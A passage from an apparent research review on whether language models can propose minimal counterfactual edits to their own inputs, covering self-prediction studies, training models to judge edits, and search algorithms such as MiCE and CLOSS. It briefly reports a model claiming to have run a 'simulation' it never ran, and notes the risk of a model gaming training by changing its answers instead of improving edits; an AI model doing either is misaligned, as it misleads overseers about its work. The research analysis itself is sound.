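This method would work well if the predictions were accurate. Suppose that only the area of a 10,000 sq ft house may change, and that the model never prices a smaller house above a larger one. The table has 19 smaller areas. Each correct prediction can rule out about half of the remaining areas, so five predictions are enough to find the largest one that changes the answer.

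Validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, or about 30 more houses out of 1,600. Mean excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033, so the gain may come just from slightly larger edits. It is also about the size of an incidental fluctuation, since raising the temperature from 0 to 1 under the ordinary minimal prompt lowered the same model's validity from 21.4% to 19.8%.

The instructions did change what the model wrote. It worked through candidates and sometimes described a prediction as its own, but more often it kept making general statements about prices. Once, it reasoned that doubling the area would probably raise the price substantially, then added that it wasn't sure.

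Mayne and colleagues had the impression that the predictions were often wrong, but they didn't count the errors. They could have, because they already had the model's real answer for every house in the table. A count would show whether the predictions were no better than guesses or were fairly accurate and failed only near the boundary, which would be less serious.

The published paper includes one trace produced with the six-step prompt. The original house has 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors, and the model had answered "above". The model noted that bigger houses tend to cost more, considered reducing each feature by one step, and calculated the distances.

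| Change | Distance in the trace | Actual Gower's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Area from 10,000 to 9,500 sq ft | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| Bedrooms from 5 to 4 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Bathrooms from 4 to 3 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Floors from 3 to 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The model did not divide by the number of features, so all its distances are four times too large. This doesn't change their order, so reducing the area is still the smallest change.

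The model chose this cut before considering whether it would work. It then wrote that 500 sq ft "might be enough to tip the price below the threshold". To confirm this, it announced a simulation, but it just listed the four new values and wrote that, "based on my internal model", the house would probably be priced below $1,500,000. It gave no further reason. It then rejected the idea that several smaller changes might be closer still, and settled on 9,500 sq ft.

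The model predicted its answer for only one edit, though the prompt required at least five. It didn't try a larger cut because it had already predicted that the smallest one would work. That prediction is correct only if the model's answer changes between 9,500 and 10,000 sq ft for a house with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The paper doesn't give the model's answer for the edited house, but that house is still one of the largest in the table, so a different answer would be surprising.

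The model picked the edit for its size and only then predicted that it would work. That order could explain why so many small edits stop short of the boundary. If the model did this with every house, its edits would be no better than the fixed rule of always removing 500 sq ft, but one trace can't show how common this is.

The mention of an "internal model" is weak evidence of self-prediction, since the prompt had just told the model to simulate its "internal decision-making process". Kalyvas and colleagues similarly suspect that when a model lists the decisive words before editing a text, its stated reasons may reflect the structure of the prompt more than how it reached its decision.

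### What training rewards

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are bad at self-prediction because ordinary training never rewards them for correctly predicting what they would answer in a separate session. Models first learn to predict text, most of it about the outside world, and are later rewarded for good replies or correct solutions. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning won't fix the problem, and models will need training aimed at self-prediction. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) have since tried such training.

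Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, offer much the same explanation and add evidence from newer models. They measured how often models behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and how this varies with the situation. They then showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own rates and, separately, those of capable AI agents in general. They compared both sets of predictions with the model's actual behavior.

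Three of their models ran both with no reasoning and with a low level of reasoning. The table shows how much reasoning changed the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.19 | +0.28 |

Reasoning improved two models' predictions, but it helped more when the question was about AI agents in general than when it was about the model itself. It seems to have helped the models work out how a typical AI assistant would respond, but not how they differ from one. R1 70B did something similar when it reasoned about what houses usually cost. The parallel isn't exact, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many questions, while a counterfactual edit depends on the answer to a single input. More reasoning might have produced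 a different result.

The lack of a reward can't be the whole explanation, because models acquire many abilities that nobody trained them for directly. Some training may also reward self-knowledge indirectly. For example, a model that learns to complete long tasks can plan better if it can predict which steps it is likely to get wrong.

Models have some ability to predict their own outputs without special training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes earlier experiments by Laine and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did fairly well when asked how they would reply to a hypothetical prompt. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well and the models had to predict which one they would follow, all of them scored only slightly above chance. Models face a similar difficulty with a house priced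 close to $1,500,000, because general knowledge supports either answer.

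## Predicting the effect of a given edit

To propose a good edit, a model has to predict whether each candidate edit would change its answer. Researchers can test this skill separately by choosing the edit themselves and asking the model whether its answer would change. In 2026, three groups trained models to make these predictions, and a fourth measured how much models' explanations help with them.

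### Judging an edit and proposing one

Judging a given edit is easier than proposing the minimal counterfactual because it takes one prediction about one input rather than a series of correct predictions. The model also doesn't have to compare how far different edits are from the original input. If half the edits in a test change the answer, guessing is right half the time.

In the earlier example of an 8,000 sq ft house, the nearest valid edit was a house of 6,000 sq ft, and six nearer houses didn't change the answer. Suppose a model considers candidates from the nearest outwards, proposes the first one it predicts will work, and has an independent 90% chance of getting each prediction right. It finds the minimal counterfactual only if its first seven predictions are all right, which happens 48% of the time (0.9⁷). In another 47% of cases, it wrongly predicts that one of the six nearer houses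 will work, so it proposes an edit that is too small and fails. In the remaining 5%, it wrongly rejects the 6,000 sq ft house. So even a model that predicts the effect of single edits fairly well would often propose edits that are too small, as real models do under the minimal prompt.

In practice, a model's errors would probably cluster near the decision boundary. A model could correctly judge 90% of the houses in a table and still misjudge most of those close to the boundary, where the minimal counterfactual always lies. High average accuracy at judging edits therefore wouldn't guarantee that the edits a model proposes are minimal.

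### Edits to real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues took their edits from investigations of odd behaviour, mostly in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which adds "min" to a random number below "max" and so can return values above "max". Gemma's answer gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit that renamed the parameters to "a" and "b".

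Claude Opus 4.6 ran most of these investigations. It picked surprising answers, edited the prompts in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the borderline cases that matter most for minimal edits.

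The researchers then trained two models to answer yes or no to such claims about their own conversations. Qwen3 8B learned from 36,824 claims based on Opus's investigations. Qwen3.5 397B learned from 40,368 claims based on investigations it had run on itself. For comparison, Opus 4.8 judged the same claims from the same transcripts without this training.

Both models improved substantially on claims from new investigations. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, even on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that had supplied none of the training data. On claims about behaviour with a vague cause, both scored slightly higher than Opus: the small model scored 0.848 to Opus's 0.822, and the large one 0.852 to Opus's 0.811.

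Karvonen and colleagues also tried removing a hint from the prompt, a kind of edit that the training had not targeted. In one test, the hint was the user's own opinion, given before they asked for a moral verdict on a story. In the other, it was a cue added to an exam question, such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer. A perfect predictor would score 100% where the hint had affected the answer and 0% where it hadn't.

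| Judge | Moral verdicts: hint mattered | Moral verdicts: it didn't | Exam questions: hint mattered | Exam questions: it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3 8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5 397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

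The training carried over unevenly to the new kind of edit. Before training, the small model answered yes to almost everything. Afterwards, it judged moral verdicts better than Opus did, but on exam questions it still gave a false alarm about half the time. The large model still reported far too rarely that a hint had mattered.

None of this shows that the models used knowledge of themselves. To test whether they did, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same number about Llama. If the models had used self-knowledge, each should have become the better predictor of itself, but neither did. The training seems to have taught facts about how a model behaves, which another model can learn just as well. Opus chose the edits the small model learned from, so a stronger teacher may have helped it, but that can't explain the large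 model's gain from investigating itself.

Earlier work did find that a model can have an advantage in predicting its own behavior. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from another input, and trained models to predict whether the output would change. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of its own changes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the same team also found a self-knowledge advantage with hints, using the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may need more training data to appear when the tasks are varied.

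They also used their data to train the same models to explain a behaviour and name the edits that would demonstrate its cause, which is much closer to proposing an edit. This worked less well than training them to judge edits. When other models read the explanations before judging claims, the weakest improved, but the strongest got worse because the explanations included specific edits that were stated confidently but often wrong. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the researchers scored the explanations by their effect on the models that read them and didn't run the proposed edits.

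### Reports that follow changed behaviour

Training a model to predict its own answers can also change those answers. The training labels describe the model as it was before training, so a model that learns them perfectly may mispredict its new answers. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used this problem to test whether a model's reports follow its current behaviour or the labels.

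They asked models how their answer would change if a marked part of the input were removed, such as the words "Hint: A" in an exam question. A correct report had to say whether the answer would change and what it would be without the hint. They trained Qwen3 8B on correct reports about its original answers and penalised it for changing those answers. Its answers still changed somewhat, so for some questions the report it had been trained to give was no longer true.

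In those cases, its reports usually matched its new behaviour, although no label had described that behaviour. They matched it 79% of the time on exam questions, 82% on moral verdicts and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. A model that had only learned to reproduce the labels would have tended to report its old behaviour. Without the penalty, the model drifted much further and its reports matched the old behaviour better.

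On exam questions, 88% of the trained model's reports about itself were correct. Before training, the figure was 14% to 18% across the three tasks, even with a few examples in the prompt. Guo and colleagues checked whether the model's new behaviour was simply easier to predict by training a fresh copy of Qwen3 8B on the trained model's answers and on correct reports about them. This outside model predicted the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the trained model's own 88%.

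Another test used invented exam questions, such as one on the "Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases". These have no real answers, so general knowledge does not help. The researchers taught the model answers to some of them but gave it no reports about how hints affected those answers. It then correctly reported the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions. On new invented questions, where its answers without a hint were close to random, it was right 79.8% of the time. A model without this extra training could predict these answers only at chance.

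These results are good evidence of self-prediction. The labels came from the model's own answers, so the results can't be due to a stronger teacher. In one variation, the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct reports agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's reports fell to 69%, but they still matched Qwen's own behaviour better than they matched Llama's.

The model may make these predictions in a fairly simple way. When Guo and colleagues altered its internal activity at various points, the effects on its answers correlated strongly with the effects on its reports (0.89, compared with 0.20 before training). This suggests that the report reuses some of the processing that produces the answer. Perhaps the model works out an answer while ignoring the hint, then reports that answer.

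If so, the same approach might work for a house, but the model would have to replace a number instead of ignoring a few words. Nobody has tested this. Guo and colleagues found the same effect in four other models on exam questions, but each model learned only one task, and every edit removed a marked part of the input. They leave open whether training on one task would help with another.

### Edits that add a word or an opinion

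In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested edits that add to a question either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to say whether the insertion had changed the model's answer. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual changes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

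Fine-tuning raised the correlation for Qwen with random words from 0.24 to 0.55 on new questions from the training datasets. On two other datasets it was 0.12, no better than the 0.14 before training. The other results are hard to use because most of the fine-tuning figures differ between the paper's text and its table. The fine-tuned models also failed to apply the skill when asked to explain an answer, often writing that the inserted word had no effect.

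In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't. The table shows the correlation between mentioning the insertion and being influenced by it, before and after training.

| Model and insertion | New questions, same datasets | Other datasets |
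|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains carried over to other datasets for opinions but hardly at all for random words. This may be because the model could do well on opinions by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matched the teacher's. This rule would work without any information about how the model had reached its answer, because the inserted opinion always favoured a wrong answer and the model had access to its own answer when it wrote the explanation. No such rule exists for random words. The rule would also have failed in the hint tests by Karvonen and colleagues, because the model's answer matched the hint in every case.

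Cheah and colleagues didn't train one model to predict another, so their results can't separate self-knowledge from rules of this kind. The labels came from each model's own decisions, not a stronger teacher's. But those labels described the model before training, and the researchers acknowledge that its decisions may have moved towards the labels during training, which would raise the score without improving the explanations.

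Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve predictions about the other. The paper highlights one exception, a correlation of 0.18 for Llama. According to the text, Llama had trained on random words and was tested on opinions, but according to the table, it had trained on opinions and was tested on random words.

### Why explanations help when proposed edits fail

The results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* seem at first to conflict with the failures on tables. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to classify people, patients and moral dilemmas and to explain their answers. Five models, four of them from the 18, then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar case. For most datasets, the similar case was a real record that differed from the original in one or two features. The predictors always saw the original case and the model's answer, and predicted both with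 and without the explanation.

Explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% without explanations and from 70% to 82% with them. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is about a third fewer errors.

Most of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the share of errors removed fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, a model's own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

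In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation put the most weight on the employee's short time there, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had been at the company longer and had more education. All five predictors were right about a model's answer for this second employee when they read that model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

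GPT-5.2's explanation is useful because it identifies an important feature, even without the number of years at the company that would be enough to change the answer. A minimal edit requires that number. The records also group numbers into broad bands, such as an age between 40 and 50, so changing one feature is often a large step. In the house price table, by contrast, the model had to locate its boundary to within 500 sq ft.

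Part of the benefit also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they expected a new one 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Recognising that a small difference won't matter helps predict similar cases, but a model that proposes an edit has to find a difference that does matter.

Explanations can also raise predictors' average accuracy while misleading them in some cases. For the models the researchers checked, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

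The benefit may also be limited to simple classifications. Karvonen and colleagues found that, before training, their two models' explanations did not help readers predict the effects of edits to real conversations. They suggest that the difference may be due to the tasks, since they studied unusual behaviour in long, open-ended replies.

### Training on the edits themselves

A limited search found no study that trains a model directly on the validity and excess distance of its own proposed edits. The closest work is probably *MACRO*, which trained models on their own edits to short texts but couldn't directly reward minimal ones, because the nearest valid edit to a text is unknown. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train models so that counterfactual explanations of them are realistic and respect limits on which features can change, but it doesn't train a model to propose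 its own edits.

The small tables of houses, incomes and patients would suit such training, since a computer can score any proposed edit from the answers already collected. The main risk is that the model would earn rewards by changing its answers instead of improving its edits. For example, if it learned to price every house with one bathroom below $1,500,000, cutting a house to one bathroom would always lower its predicted price enough. A penalty on drift, like the one Guo and colleagues used, would reduce this risk, and asking the model about every row again after training would show how far the boundary had moved.

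## Edits found by search algorithms

A search algorithm tests each candidate edit on the model, so it can find valid edits even for a model that can't predict its own answers. It can also use the results to choose better candidates. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2017 and 2021, for classifiers much smaller than today's language models.

### Adjusting numbers until the score changes

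Wachter and colleagues designed their method for classifiers that turn numbers into a score. Developers train such a classifier by adjusting its weights until its scores fit the training data. The search uses the same mathematical tools, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score for the edited input, not a label, and y′ is the target score. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input x. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second.

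For a given λ, the search uses gradient descent. It repeatedly makes the small changes to the input that would reduce the total penalty fastest, until the total stops falling. It keeps raising λ and rerunning the descent until the score is close enough to the target.

An invented version of their loan example shows why λ has to rise. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, her score goes up by 0.01 for every extra £1,000, and she would reach the target score at £45,000. Suppose also that a change of £10,000 counts as a distance of 1. If the edited income is u thousand pounds short of £45,000, the total penalty is

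λ(0.01u)² + (15 − u)/10

For any λ above about 33, this is smallest when u = 500/λ, so the search stops at £40,000 when λ is 100, £44,500 when it is 1,000, and £44,950 when it is 10,000. At any fixed λ it stops short of the target, because the last few pounds would add more to the distance than they would take off the penalty for missing the target. Language models trying to make a small edit also tend to stop short, but the search has the actual score and can keep going.

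The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a value of feature k and that feature's median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute changes also lets the search put the whole change into the most effective feature. Squaring the changes first would discourage this, since one change of two units would cost 4 while two changes of one unit would cost only 2.

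Researchers showed that a poor distance measure can produce unrealistic edits, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, the search looked for the closest set of feature values with an average predicted grade. When the researchers measured distance by squared changes, without adjusting for the features' different scales, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. Grade averages normally go no higher than about 4. After the researchers adjusted for scale, the edit became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, which a real student could have.

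The first version of the search also gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The edits then changed the race of every black student in their examples to white, which exposed a bias in the network.

Gradient descent can also end in a local minimum, where every small change makes the total worse even though a better edit exists farther away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. This makes a near-minimal edit more likely but doesn't guarantee a minimal one.

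The other results from these restarts can serve as alternative explanations, but they may be nearly the same. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, addresses this by searching for several edits at once. Its objective favors edits that reach the target, stay close to the original and differ from one another. A rejected applicant might then learn that either a higher income or a smaller loan would have been enough. Seeking variety usually makes some of the edits larger than the nearest one.

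### Rewriting text until the label changes

Search algorithms for text have to choose among whole words, because they can't move from "dull" to "gripping" in small steps the way they can raise an income by £100. They therefore need a way to pick promising words.

The algorithm by Ross and colleagues, MiCE, combines the classifier with a second model that rewrites passages. The researchers first trained this editor, based on Google's T5, to fill in blanks in texts when given the text's label. It thereby learned which words go with which label. To explain a classification, the algorithm then works in rounds:

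1. It uses the classifier's gradients to find the most influential words and blanks out a certain share of the text.
2. The editor receives the target label and fills in the blanks in 15 different ways.
3. The classifier labels all 15 versions.
4. If one of them has the target label, the algorithm tries a smaller share. If none does, it tries a larger one. It tests four shares per round, all between 0% and 55%.
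5. It stops once it has an edit that flips the classifier, and keeps the smallest if there are several. Otherwise it starts another round from the three most promising versions, up to a limit of three rounds.

The algorithm's edits changed the classifier's prediction for all 5,000 film reviews, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92% of multiple-choice reading questions. On average, they changed 17% of the text for the reviews, 26% for the posts and 33% for the reading questions.

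Two simpler versions show what each part contributes. When the researchers skipped the editor's special training, the algorithm still flipped 99.5% of the film reviews but changed 36% of the text. When they trained the editor properly but blanked out random words, it flipped all the reviews and changed 26%. So even a mediocre editor can flip nearly every review if the algorithm tests enough candidates, but targeting the words that matter and training the editor to replace them makes the edits smaller.

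The resulting edits are not strictly minimal. For 76 of the reviews, Ross and colleagues also had human edits that flipped the same classifier. People changed 14.9% of the text on average and the algorithm changed 17.9%, so for at least some reviews the search missed a smaller valid edit. The algorithm also changed only about 30% of the words that people changed.

HotFlip and CLOSS are simpler because they only swap words. HotFlip (2018) uses gradients to estimate how much each replacement would move the classifier's score, then tries combinations of the best ones until the label changes. It was built to fool classifiers, without regard for how the result reads. CLOSS (2021) first has a language model suggest words that would fit the sentence, and chooses only among those.

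In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) separated writing the edits from choosing among them. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can specify the kind of change with a code, such as "negation" or "delete", and mark where it should go. Given "It is great for kids", the model might produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

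The classifier has no part in this process, so there is no loop or stopping rule. Many of the edits aren't meant to change the label. People judged that 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original label, depending on the task. To explain a particular classifier, someone has to run it on the edits and select those that change its answer.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether such edits reflect the classifier's behaviour, since the classifier is used only to filter them. This objection is weak for a single edit that passes the filter, because that edit is as valid as one from MiCE. However, nothing steers the editor towards the classifier's decision boundary, so the edits that pass may be much larger than necessary, and for some inputs none may pass.

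### What a search costs

The table compares what each method needs to explain one answer. A query is one run of the classifier on a candidate edit.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Queries per explanation | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Scores and gradients | Many, with no fixed number | The score is close enough to the target |
| MiCE | Scores and gradients | Up to 420 | An edit flips the label, or three rounds have failed |
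| Polyjuice with a filter | Answers | One per candidate | It has tested every candidate |
| Testing every possible input | Answers | One per possible input | It has tested every input |
| Self-generated counterfactual | Answers | None before the reply | The model has replied |

The limit of 420 versions comes from the settings that Ross and colleagues used. The search tests 4 × 15 = 60 versions in the first round and 180 in each of the other two. Finding an edit took about 15 seconds per film review, and they call the amount of computation their method's main shortcoming. With a large language model as the classifier, each query would take far more computation.

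Lack of access to a model's weights can be a bigger obstacle than the computation a search requires. Calculating gradients requires the weights, which are public for Llama but not for GPT-4.1 or Claude. Anyone who has only a chat service can still test candidate edits, but has to choose them without gradients.

The house price table has 1,600 rows, so Mayne and colleagues needed only 1,600 requests to find every minimal counterfactual exactly. Asking the model to propose an edit for each house takes another 1,600, so the search alone takes half as many requests. Even the best model's proposals were exactly minimal for only 24% of the houses.

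For a single house, a search can need far fewer queries if it tests candidates from the nearest outwards and stops at the first that works. For the earlier house of 8,000 sq ft, it would stop after seven queries, which would prove that the edit to 6,000 sq ft is minimal. If the nearest valid edit were a house of 3,000 sq ft instead, the search would first have to rule out 45 nearer houses.

A search that tests edits in order of size can guarantee that the first valid edit it finds is minimal. Texts, and tables with many features, have too many possible edits to test this way, so a search of realistic inputs can guarantee that an edit is valid but rarely that it is minimal.

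A search can also fail, but when MiCE runs out of rounds, the user knows that it found no edit. When a language model proposes an invalid edit, it usually words the proposal as confidently as it would for a valid one.

### Comparisons between search and prompting

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, ran five generators on the same two classifiers, using 1,000 inputs for each classifier. One classifier judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and the other judged whether a sentence answers a question. Both were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, so the results are partly of historical interest.

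Two of the generators were prompts for GPT-4 Turbo. The plain prompt asked for an edit, while the two-step prompt had the model name the important words before editing. Each table cell gives validity, closeness and perplexity, in that order. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to GPT-2, and lower values usually mean more natural writing.

| Generator | Film reviews | Question answering |
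|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63%, 0.86, 653 | 88%, 0.92, 132 |
| CLOSS | 96%, 0.75, 489 | 99%, 0.95, 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35%, 0.53, 139 | 39%, 0.69, 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 88%, 0.70, 277 | 42%, 0.77, 69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, two-step prompt | 85%, 0.72, 312 | 26%, 0.85, 80 |

CLOSS beat both prompts on both validity and closeness in both tasks. Its lead was modest for film reviews, where common sense suggests which words to change, and very large for question answering. McAleese and Keane suggest that in question answering it is hard to tell which words affect the classifier's output without access to its gradients. The two prompts showed the usual trade-off between validity and closeness, since naming the important words first made the edits closer to the original but less often valid.

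The search was successful, but its edits read less naturally than those of GPT-4 Turbo. They had a higher perplexity on both tasks, and the edits of HotFlip, which ignores how the text reads, had the highest of all. HotFlip also failed for more than a third of the film reviews. Both search algorithms could change at most 30% of each text, and HotFlip probably reached that limit more often because its replacements were less effective.

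In *CEval*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer compared MiCE and two other specialised methods with Llama 2, using common datasets and measures. They likewise found that no method was best in every respect.

These comparisons are only indirect evidence about self-generated counterfactuals, because GPT-4 Turbo was editing texts for BERT, with no access to BERT's internals and no basis for predicting its quirks. A model editing texts for itself might do better, although the results on self-prediction give little reason to expect a large advantage without special training.

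More recent work tests more directly whether querying the classifier helps. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had three open language models edit texts to change the label BERT gave them. BERT classified each edited text, and if the label hadn't changed, the language model received feedback and tried again, up to a maximum number of attempts. The next table compares a single plain request with this method when the language model wrote its own feedback. The figures are averages over the three models, calculated from the published results. Similarity is the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings.

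| Texts | Validity: one request | Validity: test and retry | Similarity: one request | Similarity: test and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 73% | 99% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| News topics | 30% | 79% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Entailment, editing the passage | 39% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Entailment, editing the statement | 49% | 73% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Validity rose on every task, and the edits were clearly larger only for news topics. This may be because an article about politics has to change its subject to count as sports, so most of the small edits from a single request failed.

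The feedback made little difference. The smallest model, OLMo2 7B, averaged 40% validity over the four tasks with a single request, 75% with testing and retries but no feedback, and 78% with written feedback added. The prompts were not identical, so better wording may explain part of the rise from 40% to 75%. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from checking each edit and stopping when one works. When Wang and colleagues let the models continue after a success, the models sometimes turned valid edits back into invalid ones.

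The house price table comes closest to a direct comparison, because the exhaustive search and the proposals concern the same model and inputs. However, an exhaustive search is perfect by definition, so the table shows how far the proposals fall short of perfect but doesn't show how they would compare with a practical search, which tests a small part of the possible inputs.

An open model such as Llama 3.3 70B would allow a fairer test. Researchers could ask it for edits to a set of film reviews, run an algorithm such as CLOSS on the same model and reviews, and compare the sizes of the edits where both methods changed the answer. They would also need to report the number of queries, since a search that tests 400 candidates should do better than a single guess.

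### Do people want the smallest edit?

A search may work perfectly and still return an edit that nobody finds helpful. The law student with a grade average of 8.4 is one example. According to a study cited in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), up to 30% of the edits from search methods can fall outside the range of realistic data in some domains.

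Delaney and colleagues also asked what edits people would make themselves. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 labeled as a 3. The students could draw and erase on each image to help the program label it correctly. Half of them were also told to make the smallest possible changes. Four algorithms then edited the same digits.

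The students made significantly larger changes than three of the four algorithms. The instruction to keep changes small only reduced the difference. The students typically turned an ambiguous digit into a clear one, and the network's estimated confidence in the new label averaged 0.94 for their edits, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms'. In a pilot study with five people and simple sketches, the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels too faintly to see.

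Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer edits that resemble a typical member of the new class. Their results are better evidence about the edits people make than about the explanations people need. The students were asked to help a program, which gave them a reason to make the digit as clear as possible. The editing tool apparently gave them no way to check whether a change was enough, so even a student who wanted a minimal edit had to guess, and it made sense to change more than seemed necessary. Language models also can't check an edit they propose in a single reply, and under the unconstrained prompt they too change more than necessary.

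People also don't always make larger edits than algorithms do. In the comparison by Ross and colleagues, people made slightly smaller edits to film reviews than MiCE did. The two experiments differ in many ways, but their results probably differ partly because changing a few words can reverse a review in a way any reader recognises, whereas changing a few pixels rarely turns a 3 into a convincing 5.

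Defenders of search can reply that plausibility can be part of the objective:

arg min over x′ of [penalty for missing the target + distance from the original + penalty for being unrealistic]

One way to measure the last term is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Because it learns from real examples, it reconstructs unrealistic inputs less accurately, so the size of its error can serve as the penalty. CLOSS and MiCE do something similar for text by using a language model to suggest the words.

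The constraint is even simpler to apply in a complete table. Someone could delete implausible rows, such as the 17-year-old with a doctorate, and find the nearest valid row among the rest without further queries. The new edit can't be smaller than the old one, because the search has fewer rows, but it is still the smallest edit that meets the user's conditions.

Three of the four algorithms that Delaney and colleagues tested had constraints of this kind. One produced digits that were almost as useful as the students' edits for training a simple classifier (a score of 49.3, compared with 50.1 for the students and 42.7 for the algorithm without a constraint). Another made changes about as large as the students', but it often found no edit for the sketches, and the network's confidence in the new label was the lowest of all. None of the three added anything like rotor blades. So current constraints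 make edits more realistic by some measures but don't reproduce the edits people make.

It is also unclear how much users care. In one series of studies described by Delaney and colleagues, people rated a newer method's edits as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. In another study, people showed no sign of being able to tell whether edits had been made with a plausibility constraint. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate edits to ten news articles. The raters much preferred edits from the test-and-retry method to those from a single request, even though test-and-retry had made larger changes to news articles. But many of the single-request edits didn't work, so the raters may have been judging whether the edits worked instead of how large they were.

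For developers looking for faults, the smallest edit can be the most useful even when it reads oddly. MiCE changed only the rating at the end of one film review, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's answer switched from positive to negative. The edited review makes little sense because it still praises the acting, the characters and the story. Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews where MiCE had changed at most 5% of the text, and found that it altered numerical ratings far more often than their frequency would suggest. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review. An edit that also rewrote the praise would have read more naturally but hidden this reliance.

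## Sampling several edits and testing each

A language model can write a plausible edit in a single reply but can't reliably tell whether it will work. Testing the edit in a fresh context shows whether it is valid. If it isn't, the model proposes another, and the user sees only an edit that has passed.

### Food recalls and film reviews

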